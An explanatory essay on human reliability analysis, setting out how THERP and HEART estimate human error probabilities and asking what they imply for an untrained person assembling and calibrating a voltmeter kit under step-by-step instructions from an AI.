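# Human error probabilities and untrained people who follow an AI's instructions

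## Human error probabilities and the case of an untrained follower

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of identifying the errors people may make in a task and estimating how likely each one is. Engineers developed it for weapons factories and nuclear power plants, where a valve left shut can matter as much as a broken pump. Over about sixty years, they have compiled tables of error probabilities for ordinary acts such as reading a meter, picking the right switch or soldering a joint. If an AI system directs an untrained person step by step through a long physical job, how often will the job succeed, and are the industrial figures useful for estimating this?

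AI systems know a great deal about skilled work that they cannot carry out themselves. If an ordinary person following instructions can stand in for a skilled one, an AI can get done whatever it can explain, from boiler repairs to work that governments want to keep difficult. If ordinary people get too many steps wrong, good explanations will not be enough to finish many long jobs. Researchers have begun to test this directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, reports a randomised trial of novices using large language models (LLMs) in a real laboratory. But trials are slow, and each one covers only the tasks its designers chose. An analyst with an error table can produce an estimate for almost any job without running a trial, which is much of the method's appeal but also a reason for suspicion.

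### Errors and opportunities

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines the human error probability (HEP) as the number of times people made a particular kind of error divided by the number of chances they had to make it. *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)* (Rigby, 1967) reproduces a file card that shows this calculation with data from Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque. Between January 1960 and August 1961, inspectors examined 12,587 electrical connectors in nuclear weapons and attributed 51 defects to human error, which gives an HEP of about 0.004, or four errors per thousand connectors. The card splits the total into 19 connectors with bent pins, 12 with missing parts, 11 with external damage and 9 with bad joins, so each kind of error has its own smaller HEP (0.0015 for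 bent pins).

The denominator of an HEP, the number of opportunities for error, is harder to get right than the numerator, the number of errors. Suppose a factory finds ten bad solder joints in a hundred units. The HEP is 0.1 if each unit has one joint, but 0.001 if each has a hundred. Rigby complained that people who collected error data seldom understood this, and called figures without good information about the denominator "essentially useless" except as a list of things that can go wrong.

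In this field, an error is an action that falls outside a limit of acceptability set by the system, and the word carries no blame. Swain and Guttmann thought that most errors in a well-run plant came from the work situation, such as confusing labels or awkward procedures, and comparatively few from the character of the worker. They distinguish errors of omission, in which a person leaves out a task or a step, from errors of commission, in which the person does it wrongly. Commission also covers acting out of order, acting too early or too late, and doing something extra that nobody asked for. They call these extra acts the weak link of the whole method, since no analyst can think of them all in advance. This limitation matters somewhat more when the person at the bench is a beginner, who has had less chance to learn what not to touch.

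Many errors do no harm, either through luck or through recovery, which means that somebody detects and corrects the error before it spoils the result. Factory figures in Rook's *Reduction of Human Error in Industrial Production* (1962) show how far an error's frequency can differ from its importance. Assemblers left a hole in the solder on about 7 joints in every 100, but Rook estimated the chance that such a hole would make the finished unit fail at 1 in 10,000. They splashed solder only about once in 1,000 operations, but a splash had an 8 percent chance of ruining the unit, which made splashes the largest single contributor to predicted failures. These error rates already exclude mistakes that the assemblers noticed and corrected themselves, so anyone who uses them and then subtracts something for self-correction counts the same recovery twice.

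The methods start from a nominal HEP, the figure for a type of task before any correction for the circumstances. They then adjust it for performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as stress, training or the quality of the instructions that raise or lower an HEP. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, divide PSFs into internal ones, which people bring to the job (skill, ability, attitude), and external ones, which belong to the situation and the equipment. The Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), a briefing note for industry, gives the example of a crew moving a container by crane over a production area. The nominal HEP for shifting a load by following a procedure is 0.003, or three errors in 1,000 lifts. The analysts judged that the crew would be working under some time pressure,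 so they multiplied this by six to get 0.018.

Nominal error probabilities for skilled actions usually lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, according to *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012). To interpret these numbers, one needs to know how much work each covers, which differs between methods. THERP gives error rates for single steps, HEART gives them for whole types of task, and SPAR-H has two base rates and eight multipliers. The crane figure of 0.003 comes from HEART and covers an entire lift, with seven sub-tasks. The Energy Institute also quotes a figure of 0.003 from THERP, but it covers a single action, choosing the wrong control from a row of similar controls distinguished only by their labels. An analyst who applied the crane figure separately to every shackle and bolt would be making a large mistake that the calculation wouldn't reveal.

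The largest unit is the human failure event, which is the failure of a whole human task as it appears in a plant's risk model. One event may cover many steps. Boring notes that HRA has no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, and that this confuses comparisons between methods.

### From weapons assembly to reactor safety

HRA began with nuclear weapons. Kelly and Boring date the first analysis to Sandia in the 1950s, and Swain (1963) mentions in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* that the laboratory had applied the general procedure to a weapon system about ten years earlier. Sandia had an unusual reason to study human error, because its designers worked on the principle that a weapon should need no testing in the field, and a mistake on the assembly line could therefore go undetected in the finished product for years.

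Rook reviewed roughly 23,000 production defects and attributed 82 percent of them directly to human error. The records gave rates for the most common mistakes in electronics assembly: 1 in 1,000 for wiring in a component backwards, 6 in 10,000 for swapping two wires, 2 in 10,000 for using a part of the wrong value, and 5 in 100,000 for omitting a solder joint. Rook then applied these rates to a device with about 20 miniature vacuum tubes and six circuit boards, and estimated that 16 percent of units would fail from assembly errors alone if nobody inspected or tested them. A few changes to the work, including a simple fixture that held the right parts in position for comparison, would reduce this to 7 percent. Rook offered the exercise mainly as an illustration and trusted the ranking of the errors more than the totals.

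Swain explained the purpose of the early figures in *Human Error Quantification*, at the November 1962 symposium where THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) was first presented publicly. Swain said that design engineers take more notice of a number than of a phrase like "highly error-likely", and that an estimate correct to within a factor of ten is often all they need. Swain also acknowledged that "the psychologist's thumb is still required on the scales" to produce the numbers.

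James Altman, of the American Institute for Research, showed the same audience how large such an adjustment could be. His group had compiled error rates, largely from laboratory experiments, that averaged 0.32 per action, which was far too high for real operators. Earlier field studies suggested a 13 percent chance of one or more errors in a military mission, and the relevant missions averaged about 50 actions per operator. The group divided 0.13 by 50 to get 0.0026 errors per action, then scaled every laboratory rate down by the ratio of the two averages, a reduction of more than a hundredfold. The group explained the gap by saying that experimenters design their tasks to produce plenty of errors, which is plausible, and Swain reported that Rook's factory rates for certain assembly tasks fell within a factor of two to four of the scaled estimates. Still, the correction rests on one rough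 average from trained military operators.

In 1969, Boring recounts, Swain discussed extending this work to nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher, and by 1975 THERP was part of WASH-1400, a large American study of reactor safety. A refined version followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the final handbook came out in 1983. The nuclear industry wanted a number to put into probabilistic risk assessment, which models an accident as a chain of points where something either works or fails. Engineering data supply the probability that a pump will fail, and HRA supplies the probability that an operator will fail to open a valve.

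In the abstract of the handbook's 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann claim only that the probabilities should be adequate for judging the "relative merits" of different equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". They add in the introduction that most of their HEPs are extrapolations from related measurements or their own best judgment. They also say that their predictions apply to people adequately trained for the task, and that assuming people will always do what they are told is one of the more common mistakes in the field.

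Estimating how often a beginner will finish a long job differs from these uses because it depends on the actual size of the error probabilities. If every figure in a table is three times too low, the table can still show which of two control panels is the better design, because both panels' figures are off by the same factor. But the estimated success rate for a long job will be too high, and the mistake compounds because it enters at every step.

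### A job of 120 steps

In a hypothetical example, a person buys a small bench voltmeter as a kit and has to assemble and calibrate it by following 120 instructions. Carrying out one instruction once is a step, the smallest unit that gets its own human error probability (HEP).

An untrained follower is someone with no training in the work who carries it out from instructions. The follower here is an adult with normal eyesight and steady hands who reads well, wants the voltmeter to work, has no deadline, and has never held a soldering iron. The AI instructor tells the follower what to do one step at a time, in speech or text, and answers questions. At least at first, its instructions are correct and in the right order. It may also watch through the follower's phone and check the work. This checking matters a good deal because the follower does not know what a bad joint looks like and has nobody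 else in the room to ask.

Most of the steps are simple selections, in which the follower has to find the right thing and put it in the right place. Anyone who can read a label is physically able to do this. The other steps need manual skill, so a person can understand the instruction perfectly and still carry it out badly.

| Stage | Steps | Simple selections | Steps that need manual skill |
|---|---|---|---|
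| Sort the parts | 1–24 | 24: find the part with a given label or colour code | none |
| Build the circuit board | 25–66 | 28: place a component in its marked position, the right way round | 14: solder a joint |
| Wire and close the case | 67–98 | 30: fit a labelled connector, insert a screw | 2: strip a wire and crimp on a terminal |
| Calibrate | 99–120 | 18: set a switch, read a digital display | 4: turn a tiny adjusting screw until the reading settles |
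| Total | 120 | 100 | 20 |

A follower who skips a connector makes an error of omission, while one who pushes it into the neighbouring socket makes an error of commission. If the AI notices on camera that a diode is the wrong way round and the follower turns it before soldering, that is recovery, and the error has no consequences.

The job succeeds if, after step 120, the voltmeter agrees with a reference source to within the manual's tolerance at every test voltage. Cosmetic faults and errors corrected along the way do not matter, but giving up counts as failure. An ugly joint that conducts is therefore a success, just as most of the holes in the solder in Rook's factory were harmless. The factory tables cover several of the same acts, including reversing a diode and leaving out a joint, but their error rates come from people who assembled electronics for a living.

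## THERP: error rates for single steps

In THERP, the analyst divides a job into single actions, on the same scale as the kit's 120 instructions. The analyst then looks up an error probability for each one in a table, corrects it for the circumstances and combines the results. The tables are in chapter 20 of the final handbook, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) shows how to use them, with a reactor emergency as the worked example. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), for the US nuclear regulator's staff, still included a lesson on THERP, an exercise and about fifty pages of its tables.

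### From a procedure to a list of possible errors

In Bell and Swain's example, a reactor has a small leak of cooling water and the operators are following a written emergency procedure. The analyst visits the plant and asks an operator to talk through the procedure. The analyst keeps asking questions until able to do the job, or at least to follow everything the operator does.

These conversations affect the estimates. The operators at this plant thought of adjusting four injection valves as one task, so they would remember all four or forget all four. Bell and Swain therefore assigned one probability of omission to the whole group. The operators also said they knew the cooldown procedure too well to need the document, so Bell and Swain counted forgetting to start the procedure as a single possible omission, however many steps it contained.

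The analyst then makes a table with a row for each action, listing the equipment, its location, the signal that shows the operator the action has worked, and the errors that seem likely. One valve is the only one in its stairwell, so nobody can pick the wrong one. Four switches in the ventilation room are on a wall with dozens of similar ones, so each gets its own selection error. Coloured tape marks off the four injection valve switches, but the last is next to a lookalike, so Bell and Swain allow a selection error for that one only. They list 27 possible errors in the control room and four for the operator who goes out into the plant. They seldom include the extra, unrequested acts that Swain and Guttmann called the method's weak link.

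For the voltmeter kit, the equivalent would be to watch a few people build one. A follower told to put a certain diode in its marked position could make at least three errors: skipping the step, picking up the wrong part, or putting the right part in backwards. The analyst needs a probability for each.

### Looking up the nominal HEP

Errors of omission depend mainly on how the person receives the instructions, and errors of commission on the equipment. The entries in the 1983 tables that matter most to somebody following a procedure are these:

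| Error | Nominal HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Omit a step from a written list of up to 10 items, ticking off each one | 0.001 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Omit a step from a longer list, ticking off each one | 0.003 | 0.001–0.009 |
| Omit a step from a list of up to 10 items, without ticking | 0.003 | 0.001–0.009 |
| Omit a step from a longer list, without ticking | 0.01 | 0.003–0.03 |
| Choose the wrong control, or the wrong valve switch, among similar ones that differ only in their labels | 0.003 | 0.001–0.009 |
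| Choose the wrong control when the panel groups them clearly by function | 0.001 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Misread a number on a digital display | 0.001 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Misread a number on a meter with a needle | 0.003 | 0.001–0.009 |
| Misread a number on a graph | 0.01 | 0.003–0.03 |
| Turn a two-position switch the wrong way | 0.0001 | 0.00001–0.001 |

The bounds come from an error factor, which is 3 for every row except the last, where it is 10. The lower bound is the HEP divided by the error factor, and the upper bound is the HEP multiplied by it. Formally, the HEP is the median of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), and the bounds are its 5th and 95th percentiles. Bell and Swain warn that the bounds are based on judgment and are not statistical confidence limits.

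Most entries are 0.001, 0.003 or 0.01, so neighbouring values differ by a factor of about three, which is also the usual error factor. Ticking off the steps of a long list reduces the probability of omitting a step from 0.01 to 0.003. That would be a large benefit, but each figure is at the edge of the other's uncertainty bounds, and the tables are too coarse to support finer distinctions.

Bell and Swain use a probability of 0.01 for each omission in their control room example because the emergency procedure has more than ten steps and no place to tick them off. They use it even though they analyze fewer than ten of those steps, since the operator still has to keep track of the whole list. By the same reasoning, someone working alone from the kit's printed manual would have a 0.01 chance of skipping any given instruction, or 0.003 if they could tick off each one.

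THERP has a separate table for spoken instructions. When the instructions are detailed and the listener does not write them down, the chance of forgetting an item is 0.001 with one item to remember, 0.003 with two, 0.01 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.1 with five. The table stops at five because Swain and Guttmann assume that anyone given more would write them down. Bell and Swain use the three-item value for the operator who leaves the control room, who has jobs on three levels of the plant and no copy of the procedure. Each job therefore gets a 0.01 chance of omission.

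An AI instructor that gives one instruction and waits for the follower to finish would keep the probability of error at 0.001. If it read out five at once, the chance of the follower forgetting an item would be a hundred times higher. This is one of the few places where the handbook bears directly on how such a system should give instructions.

Most of the HEPs in the handbook's tables are for rule-based actions, in which a person carries out an instruction or a known rule. The handbook has a separate model for diagnosing what has gone wrong in an emergency. In that model, the chance of a correct diagnosis depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble. Following the kit's instructions is rule-based work as long as everything goes well. If the finished voltmeter shows nothing, the follower or the AI has to diagnose the fault.

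The tables also contain no rate for soldering a joint, so they have nothing to offer for 14 of the kit's 20 manual steps.

### Where the numbers came from

Most of these figures are the extrapolations and judgments that Swain and Guttmann acknowledged. Bell and Swain complain of a "dearth of actuarial data". In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann group their sources as nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion.

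These sources have different weaknesses. Industrial and military records come from real work but, as Rigby complained, often lack a reliable count of opportunities for error. Artificial tasks make those opportunities easy to count, but Altman's group concluded that they can inflate error rates. Experts can estimate a rate for any task, even without data. Each entry in the final tables is a single number, so a reader cannot tell how much of it rests on opinion rather than measurement.

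The argument for borrowing figures is that two tasks can demand the same behaviour on quite different equipment. Picking one labelled switch from a row of similar switches in a reactor control room resembles picking one labelled component from a tray on a kitchen table. Bell and Swain accept such transfers, but they want someone trained in the study of human performance to judge the similarity. They also tell analysts to use better data wherever they can find it, so an analyst could use Rook's factory rates for the solder joints.

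In 1983, Bell and Swain described THERP's models as not validated "in the strictest sense" and presented the procedure as an attempt to standardise what analysts do. The regulator was planning a data bank and collecting error rates from simulators, and Bell and Swain expected the uncertainty to shrink considerably.

### Correcting for stress and experience

The nominal HEPs apply when the plant is operating normally, nobody is under unusual stress or wearing protective clothing, the lighting and noise are acceptable, and management is about as strict as the industry average. The staff must also be licensed and qualified, and have been in their present jobs for at least six months. When conditions differ, the analyst corrects the figures in two ways.

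One kind of correction applies to particular errors. For example, the analyst moves the HEP for choosing the wrong control towards its upper bound if a plant's labels are unusually poor, and towards its lower bound if they are unusually good. There is no formula for how far to move it.

The other kind applies to everything the person does, and here there are fixed multipliers. The most important are those for stress and experience, which Swain and Guttmann set out in Table 20-16 of the final handbook:

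| Level of stress | Type of task | Skilled person | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | any | × 2 | × 2 |
| Optimum | step-by-step | × 1 | × 1 |
| Optimum | dynamic | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high | step-by-step | × 2 | × 4 |
| Moderately high | dynamic | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | step-by-step | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | dynamic | HEP of 0.25 | HEP of 0.5 |

The last row contains probabilities that replace the nominal HEP instead of multiplying it. A skilled person doing a dynamic task in fear of their life gets it wrong a quarter of the time, and a novice half the time.

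A step-by-step task is essentially one well-defined action, such as turning a switch. A dynamic task involves more interaction with the equipment, such as making decisions or keeping track of several things at once. For Bell and Swain, an operator who watches the reactor's pressure and temperature and works the heaters to keep both within limits is doing a dynamic task.

Swain and Guttmann define a novice as somebody with less than six months' experience in the tasks being assessed, and a skilled person as somebody with six months or more. Both have the required licence or certificate. A THERP novice is therefore a trained and qualified member of staff who is new to the work, which is very different from an untrained person.

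At optimum stress, the table has no penalty for inexperience in step-by-step work, so a newly qualified technician following a procedure has the same HEPs as a colleague with ten years in the job. The HEPs for novices and skilled people differ only when the task becomes dynamic or the stress rises, and wherever they differ, the novice's is exactly twice the skilled person's. Under moderately high stress, a novice's HEPs for step-by-step work rise fourfold, doubling once for the stress and again for the inexperience.

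The pattern is plausible. A clear procedure makes up for most of what a calm beginner lacks, since the beginner has time to read each step twice. Under pressure, or with several things to watch, an experienced person can fall back on habits that a beginner doesn't have. But probably nobody measured a factor of exactly two in five different conditions. The regularity looks like a sensible rule chosen by people who had little data.

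Some evidence supported the figures for extreme stress, but none of it came from reactors. In a chapter of their 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann discuss Ronan's study of aircrews in emergencies and Berkun's experiments with soldiers who believed they were in danger. The same chapter contains a "doubling rule", separate from the doubling for novices, for people who try to correct a mistake under severe time pressure. Their error probability doubles with each failed attempt, so someone who starts at 0.25 has a probability of 0.5 on the second try and is certain to fail on the third.

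The analyst chooses the stress level, and this choice can matter more than anything in the main tables. Bell and Swain assume moderately high stress because their operators are following an emergency procedure an hour after the leak began. Boring and Gertman's exercise also concerns a leak of reactor coolant, but its operators act immediately after a high-radiation alarm, and the analysis assumes threat stress, the extreme level. For skilled staff doing step-by-step work, the higher stress level raises the multiplier from two to five.

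### One step of the kit

Suppose the AI instructor asks for a particular resistor from a tray of similar ones, each with a printed label. The closest table entry is choosing the wrong control from a group distinguished only by labels, which has a nominal HEP of 0.003. The follower has no deadline and nothing to fear, so the stress is optimum, and picking out a part is a single well-defined action. The multiplier is therefore one, even for novices, and the HEP stays at 0.003, or three wrong resistors in 1,000 attempts.

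Suppose somebody needs the voltmeter within the hour, and the analyst judges the stress to be moderately high. A skilled person's HEP would be 0.003 × 2 = 0.006, and a novice's would be 0.003 × 4 = 0.012, or about one wrong resistor in 83. Bell and Swain widen the error factor from 3 to 5 for step-by-step tasks at this level of stress, which would put the novice's HEP between about 0.002 and 0.06.

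These figures cover only the choice of part. The follower could also forget the instruction, but with one spoken instruction at a time this adds 0.001 at optimum stress, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the 0.003. With a long printed list and no way to tick off steps, the chance of an omission would be 0.01, and the follower would be more likely to skip the step than to choose the wrong part.

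The four calibration steps with the adjusting screw are harder to classify. The follower turns the screw while watching the reading, which is closer to the operators' work with the heaters than to flipping a switch. If the analyst classifies these steps as dynamic, the novice's multiplier is 2 at optimum stress and 10 at moderately high stress. The handbook has no rate for turning the screw, but it gives a nominal HEP of 0.001 for misreading a digital display, which the multipliers raise to 0.002 and 0.01.

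### The event tree and the total

Once each possible error has a probability, the analyst draws them as a tree, in the order in which they could occur. At each fork, the left branch is success and the right branch is the error. Bell and Swain usually continue only from the successes, because in their first pass a single error is enough to count as failure. If the errors have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of getting through without any of them is

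P(success) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each probability after the first assumes that every earlier step succeeded. The chance of failing at a particular fork is the chance of reaching it multiplied by the error probability there, and the sum of these chances across all forks is the chance that the job fails.

The operator who leaves the control room makes a convenient example because the tree has only four forks:

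| Possible error | Nominal HEP | Corrections | Final HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior operator forgets to order the work | 0.01 | × 2 for stress, then about half because a colleague may give a reminder | 0.01 |
| The operator forgets the valve in the stairwell | 0.01 | × 2 for stress, × 2 for protective clothing | 0.04 |
| The operator forgets the valves in and around the pump rooms | 0.01 | × 2 for stress, × 2 for protective clothing | 0.04 |
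| The operator forgets to close off the rooms | 0.01 | × 2 for stress, × 2 for protective clothing | 0.04 |

The four failure paths have probabilities of 0.010, 0.040, 0.038 and 0.036, which add up to 0.124, so the work fails about one time in eight. With the nominal HEPs alone, the total would be 0.039, or about one time in 25. The corrections triple the estimate, and Bell and Swain concede that doubling the HEPs twice, once for stress and once for the clothing, might be too cautious for some analyses. The clothing gets its own factor because it is hot and uncomfortable and people wearing it hurry to finish.

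The control room tree is longer. The human reliability analyst lists 27 possible errors, and an engineer who understands the reactor decides which would cause the response to fail. Nine would. Another 16 would not, so the analysis leaves them out, as it would leave out the kit's cosmetic faults. The engineer sets the other two aside for a separate study because of what happened at Three Mile Island.

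For the nine errors that count, Bell and Swain calculate a 0.918 chance of success. This includes the help of a second operator, who is busy on the telephone but should catch about half of the first operator's mistakes. THERP estimates such figures with a model of dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. Two reading errors, one on a pressure chart and one on a graph, account for half of the remaining chance of failure. Misreading the graph has a nominal HEP of 0.01. Multiplying by five for a dynamic task under moderately high stress gives 0.05, and the second operator reduces this to about 0.026.

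The analyst considers recovery from errors last, mainly to save effort, and can skip it for any sequence of errors that contributes little to the plant's risk even when nobody corrects anything. Here, Bell and Swain consider an alarm that sounds when a water tank runs low, which gives an operator who has forgotten to watch the tank a second chance. They assume that ten alarms are sounding at once and that the operator has a 0.05 chance of missing this one. Accounting for the alarm lowers the probability of an uncorrected omission from 0.0102 to 0.0005 and raises the chance of overall success from 0.918 to 0.927.

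The alarm makes little difference because it corrects an error that was already fairly rare. Bell and Swain then try replacing the pressure chart with a digital display and making the graph easier to read. Together, these changes raise the chance of success to 0.958, cutting failures from about 7 in 100 to 4 in 100.

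## HEART: error rates for types of task

A full THERP analysis of the voltmeter kit would need a probability for every likely error in 120 steps. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is much quicker. The analyst classifies the task, takes a single nominal HEP for that type, and raises it for any conditions that make errors more likely. Jerry Williams proposed the method in 1985 while working for the Central Electricity Generating Board, then the main electricity producer in England and Wales. British analysts used it in the risk assessment for the Sizewell B reactor (Salmon, Stanton and Walker, *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, 2003). Williams meant it for any industry, and *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) cites applications in radiotherapy, rail and the transport of radioactive material.

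HEART assumes that each type of task has a characteristic failure rate even in perfect conditions, and that real conditions can only raise it. It therefore has no multipliers below one. A very good instructor can remove some of the reasons for raising the HEP, but cannot bring it below the nominal figure.

### Nine types of task

Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, a guide for NASA, give the nominal HEPs and their ranges. The descriptions here are slightly shortened:

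| Type | Description | Nominal HEP | 5th–95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar work, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| B | Moving a system to a new state, or back to its original one, in a single attempt without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| C | Complex work that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
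| D | Fairly simple work done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
| E | Routine, highly practised, quick work that needs little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
| F | Moving a system to a new state, or back to its original one, by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| G | Completely familiar routine work, done several times an hour by a highly trained and motivated person with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
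| H | Responding to a system's command with help from an automatic supervisor that interprets the situation accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |
| Other | Work that fits none of these descriptions | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 |

Each description covers both the work and the circumstances in which somebody does it. Types B and F, for example, involve the same kind of work, but the person in type B has one attempt and no procedures or supervision, while the person in type F has procedures and some checking. The HEP for type F is 87 times lower. This gap gives some reason to hope that good instructions can replace knowledge, though type F does not specify how much the person already knows.

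Type F seems to suit the kit's calibration stage. The follower takes the voltmeter from an uncalibrated state to a calibrated one, the AI instructor supplies the procedure, and the display shows whether each adjustment has worked. But the follower has never done anything like it, so another analyst could reasonably choose type A. The nominal HEP would then be 0.55 instead of 0.003, more than 180 times as high before any correction. By comparison, choosing the neighbouring row of a THERP table usually changes the answer by a factor of about three.

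Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low because two analysts can assign the same job to different task types, and a small difference in how they describe the job can change the type they choose.

### Correcting for the circumstances

After choosing a type, the analyst looks through a list of 38 error-producing conditions (EPCs), HEART's term for factors that raise an HEP. Each EPC has a maximum multiplier, which is the most the HEP should rise as the condition goes from good to bad. The maximums range from 17 for an unfamiliar situation to just over 1 for conditions such as working at an imposed pace.

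Few conditions are as bad as they could be, so the analyst also judges what proportion of each maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1. If the multipliers are M₁, M₂ and so on, and the proportions are P₁, P₂ and so on, the formula is

HEP = nominal HEP × [(M₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

A bracket equals 1 when the proportion is 0, so the condition has no effect, and it equals the full multiplier when the proportion is 1. In the crane example, the full multiplier for time shortage is 11. The Energy Institute's analysts used 6, which corresponds to a proportion of 0.5: (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6.

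The brackets multiply, so the total grows quickly. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report for Britain's safety regulator, work through a type F task with three EPCs:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is inexperienced | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The person has to unlearn an opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
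| The person misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The HEP rises from 0.003 to 0.11. Salmon and colleagues present a longer version of the same example, taken from a textbook by Barry Kirwan, in which the person also has conflicting objectives and low morale. These two fairly ordinary workplace problems multiply the HEP by 2.2 and 1.12, raising it to 0.27, which means more than one failure in four instead of one in nine.

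The largest bracket also shows what to fix first. Here it is the unlearning, so the plant should retrain the person or redesign the equipment. Williams suggested a remedy for every EPC, and choosing which to apply first depends only on which brackets are largest.

Choosing the proportions is the weakest part of the calculation. According to Salmon and colleagues, Kirwan found little published guidance on it and saw analysts do it in very different ways. The formula can also produce a result greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Williams treats any such result as certain failure.

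### Unfamiliar situations and inexperienced people

Four EPCs seem made for a beginner who follows instructions. The table gives their original multipliers, the values after Bell and Williams reviewed them, and those in the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a version of HEART that Kirwan and colleagues published for the nuclear industry in 2005:

| EPC | Original HEART | After the 2016 review | NARA |
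|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Time shortage | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Operator inexperience | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |

The first and third are worded differently, though they sound alike. Salmon and colleagues reproduce the first as "unfamiliarity with a situation which is potentially important", where the situation is also either rare or "novel". The third is "operator inexperience".

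Unfamiliarity describes the situation, while inexperience describes the person. A veteran reactor operator facing an accident that nobody at the plant has seen before is experienced but in an unfamiliar situation. A new technician doing the plant's most routine job is inexperienced but in an ordinary situation. The suggested remedies that Chandler and colleagues list also differ. For unfamiliarity, the plant should teach its staff about rare events and simulate them. For inexperience, it should specify how much experience the job requires and not make exceptions for convenience.

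On a strict reading, the multiplier of 17 is for qualified people in rare situations, and a beginner doing ordinary work gets only the multiplier of 3 for inexperience. But the word "novel" seems to include somebody who has never held a soldering iron, and Bell and Williams summarise that EPC as unfamiliarity with a task. The follower's HEP is at most three times the nominal figure if only inexperience applies, and 51 times if both EPCs apply at full strength.

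The other two EPCs do not apply to the kit as described. The original wording for time shortage refers to "time available for error detection and correction", and the follower has no deadline. The follower also has no reason to be under high emotional stress.

HEART and THERP disagree about which of these conditions matter most. In THERP, inexperience at most doubles an HEP, and the multiplier for a calm novice doing step-by-step work is 1. In HEART, inexperience alone can triple the HEP, and unfamiliarity can raise it far more. THERP gives more weight to stress. Extreme stress multiplies a skilled person's HEP by five in THERP, even for step-by-step work, whereas high emotional stress in HEART originally added only 30 percent. Part of the difference in stress is due to labelling, since HEART counts time pressure separately. But the methods still give very different results for an unhurried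 beginner, and neither includes an explanation for the difference.

Several other EPCs could apply to particular parts of the kit. One has a multiplier of 8 and covers actions that the person has no obvious way to reverse, such as overheating a component with the soldering iron. Poor feedback has a multiplier of 4, and a beginner who cannot tell a good joint from a bad one gets very little feedback. Poor information from procedures or other people has a multiplier of 3. The remedy for it includes a warning that procedures must not depend on accurate spoken communication, as they do when an AI instructor works by voice.

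### The evidence behind the multipliers

In a 1988 paper quoted by Chandler and colleagues, Williams wrote that the EPCs and their data "cannot be regarded as definitive", though they came from experiments and from studies of errors in real populations. Williams also acknowledged that the nuclear industry was reserving judgement, partly because the database had not been published. A detailed user manual followed in 1992, but Bell and Holroyd note that it is not public. British Energy, which then held it, supplied copies only on certain conditions.

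People used HEART despite the lack of published data. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) describes HEART and THERP as still the most widely used techniques. It also cautions that analysts can find it hard to establish whether a technique's basic figures came from operating experience, experiments or expert opinion.

Bell and Williams tried to find stronger evidence for the multipliers by searching thirty years of research. They assessed roughly 25,000 papers and other sources, about 40 percent of them from the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of its parent society. To qualify, a study had to vary one of the EPCs, have at least ten people in each condition, use participants representative of the working population, and report usable data on errors. They excluded studies that measured only reaction times. Fewer than 1 in 100 papers,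 180 in total, met the criteria.

For each EPC, Bell and Williams looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using their own judgement to deal with outliers. They kept 32 of the 38 EPCs unchanged and revised six, all upwards:

| Revised EPC | Old multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
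| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep (for every 24 hours of sleep lost) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| More people present than the task needs | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Age, in recall and detection tasks (for every ten years) | 1.02 | 1.16 |

They also added two new error-producing conditions. Distraction or interruption has a multiplier of 4, and time of day has a multiplier of 2.4 between the afternoon peak and the low point at about three in the morning.

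Some of these changes rest on little evidence. The new figure for extra people comes from the two studies behind the original multiplier and one later study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was in the car. For emotional stress, Bell and Williams found only a few studies with numbers, in which stressed or anxious people made 1.02 to 2.2 times as many errors. They thought the multiplier might need to be higher still but could not tell by how much.

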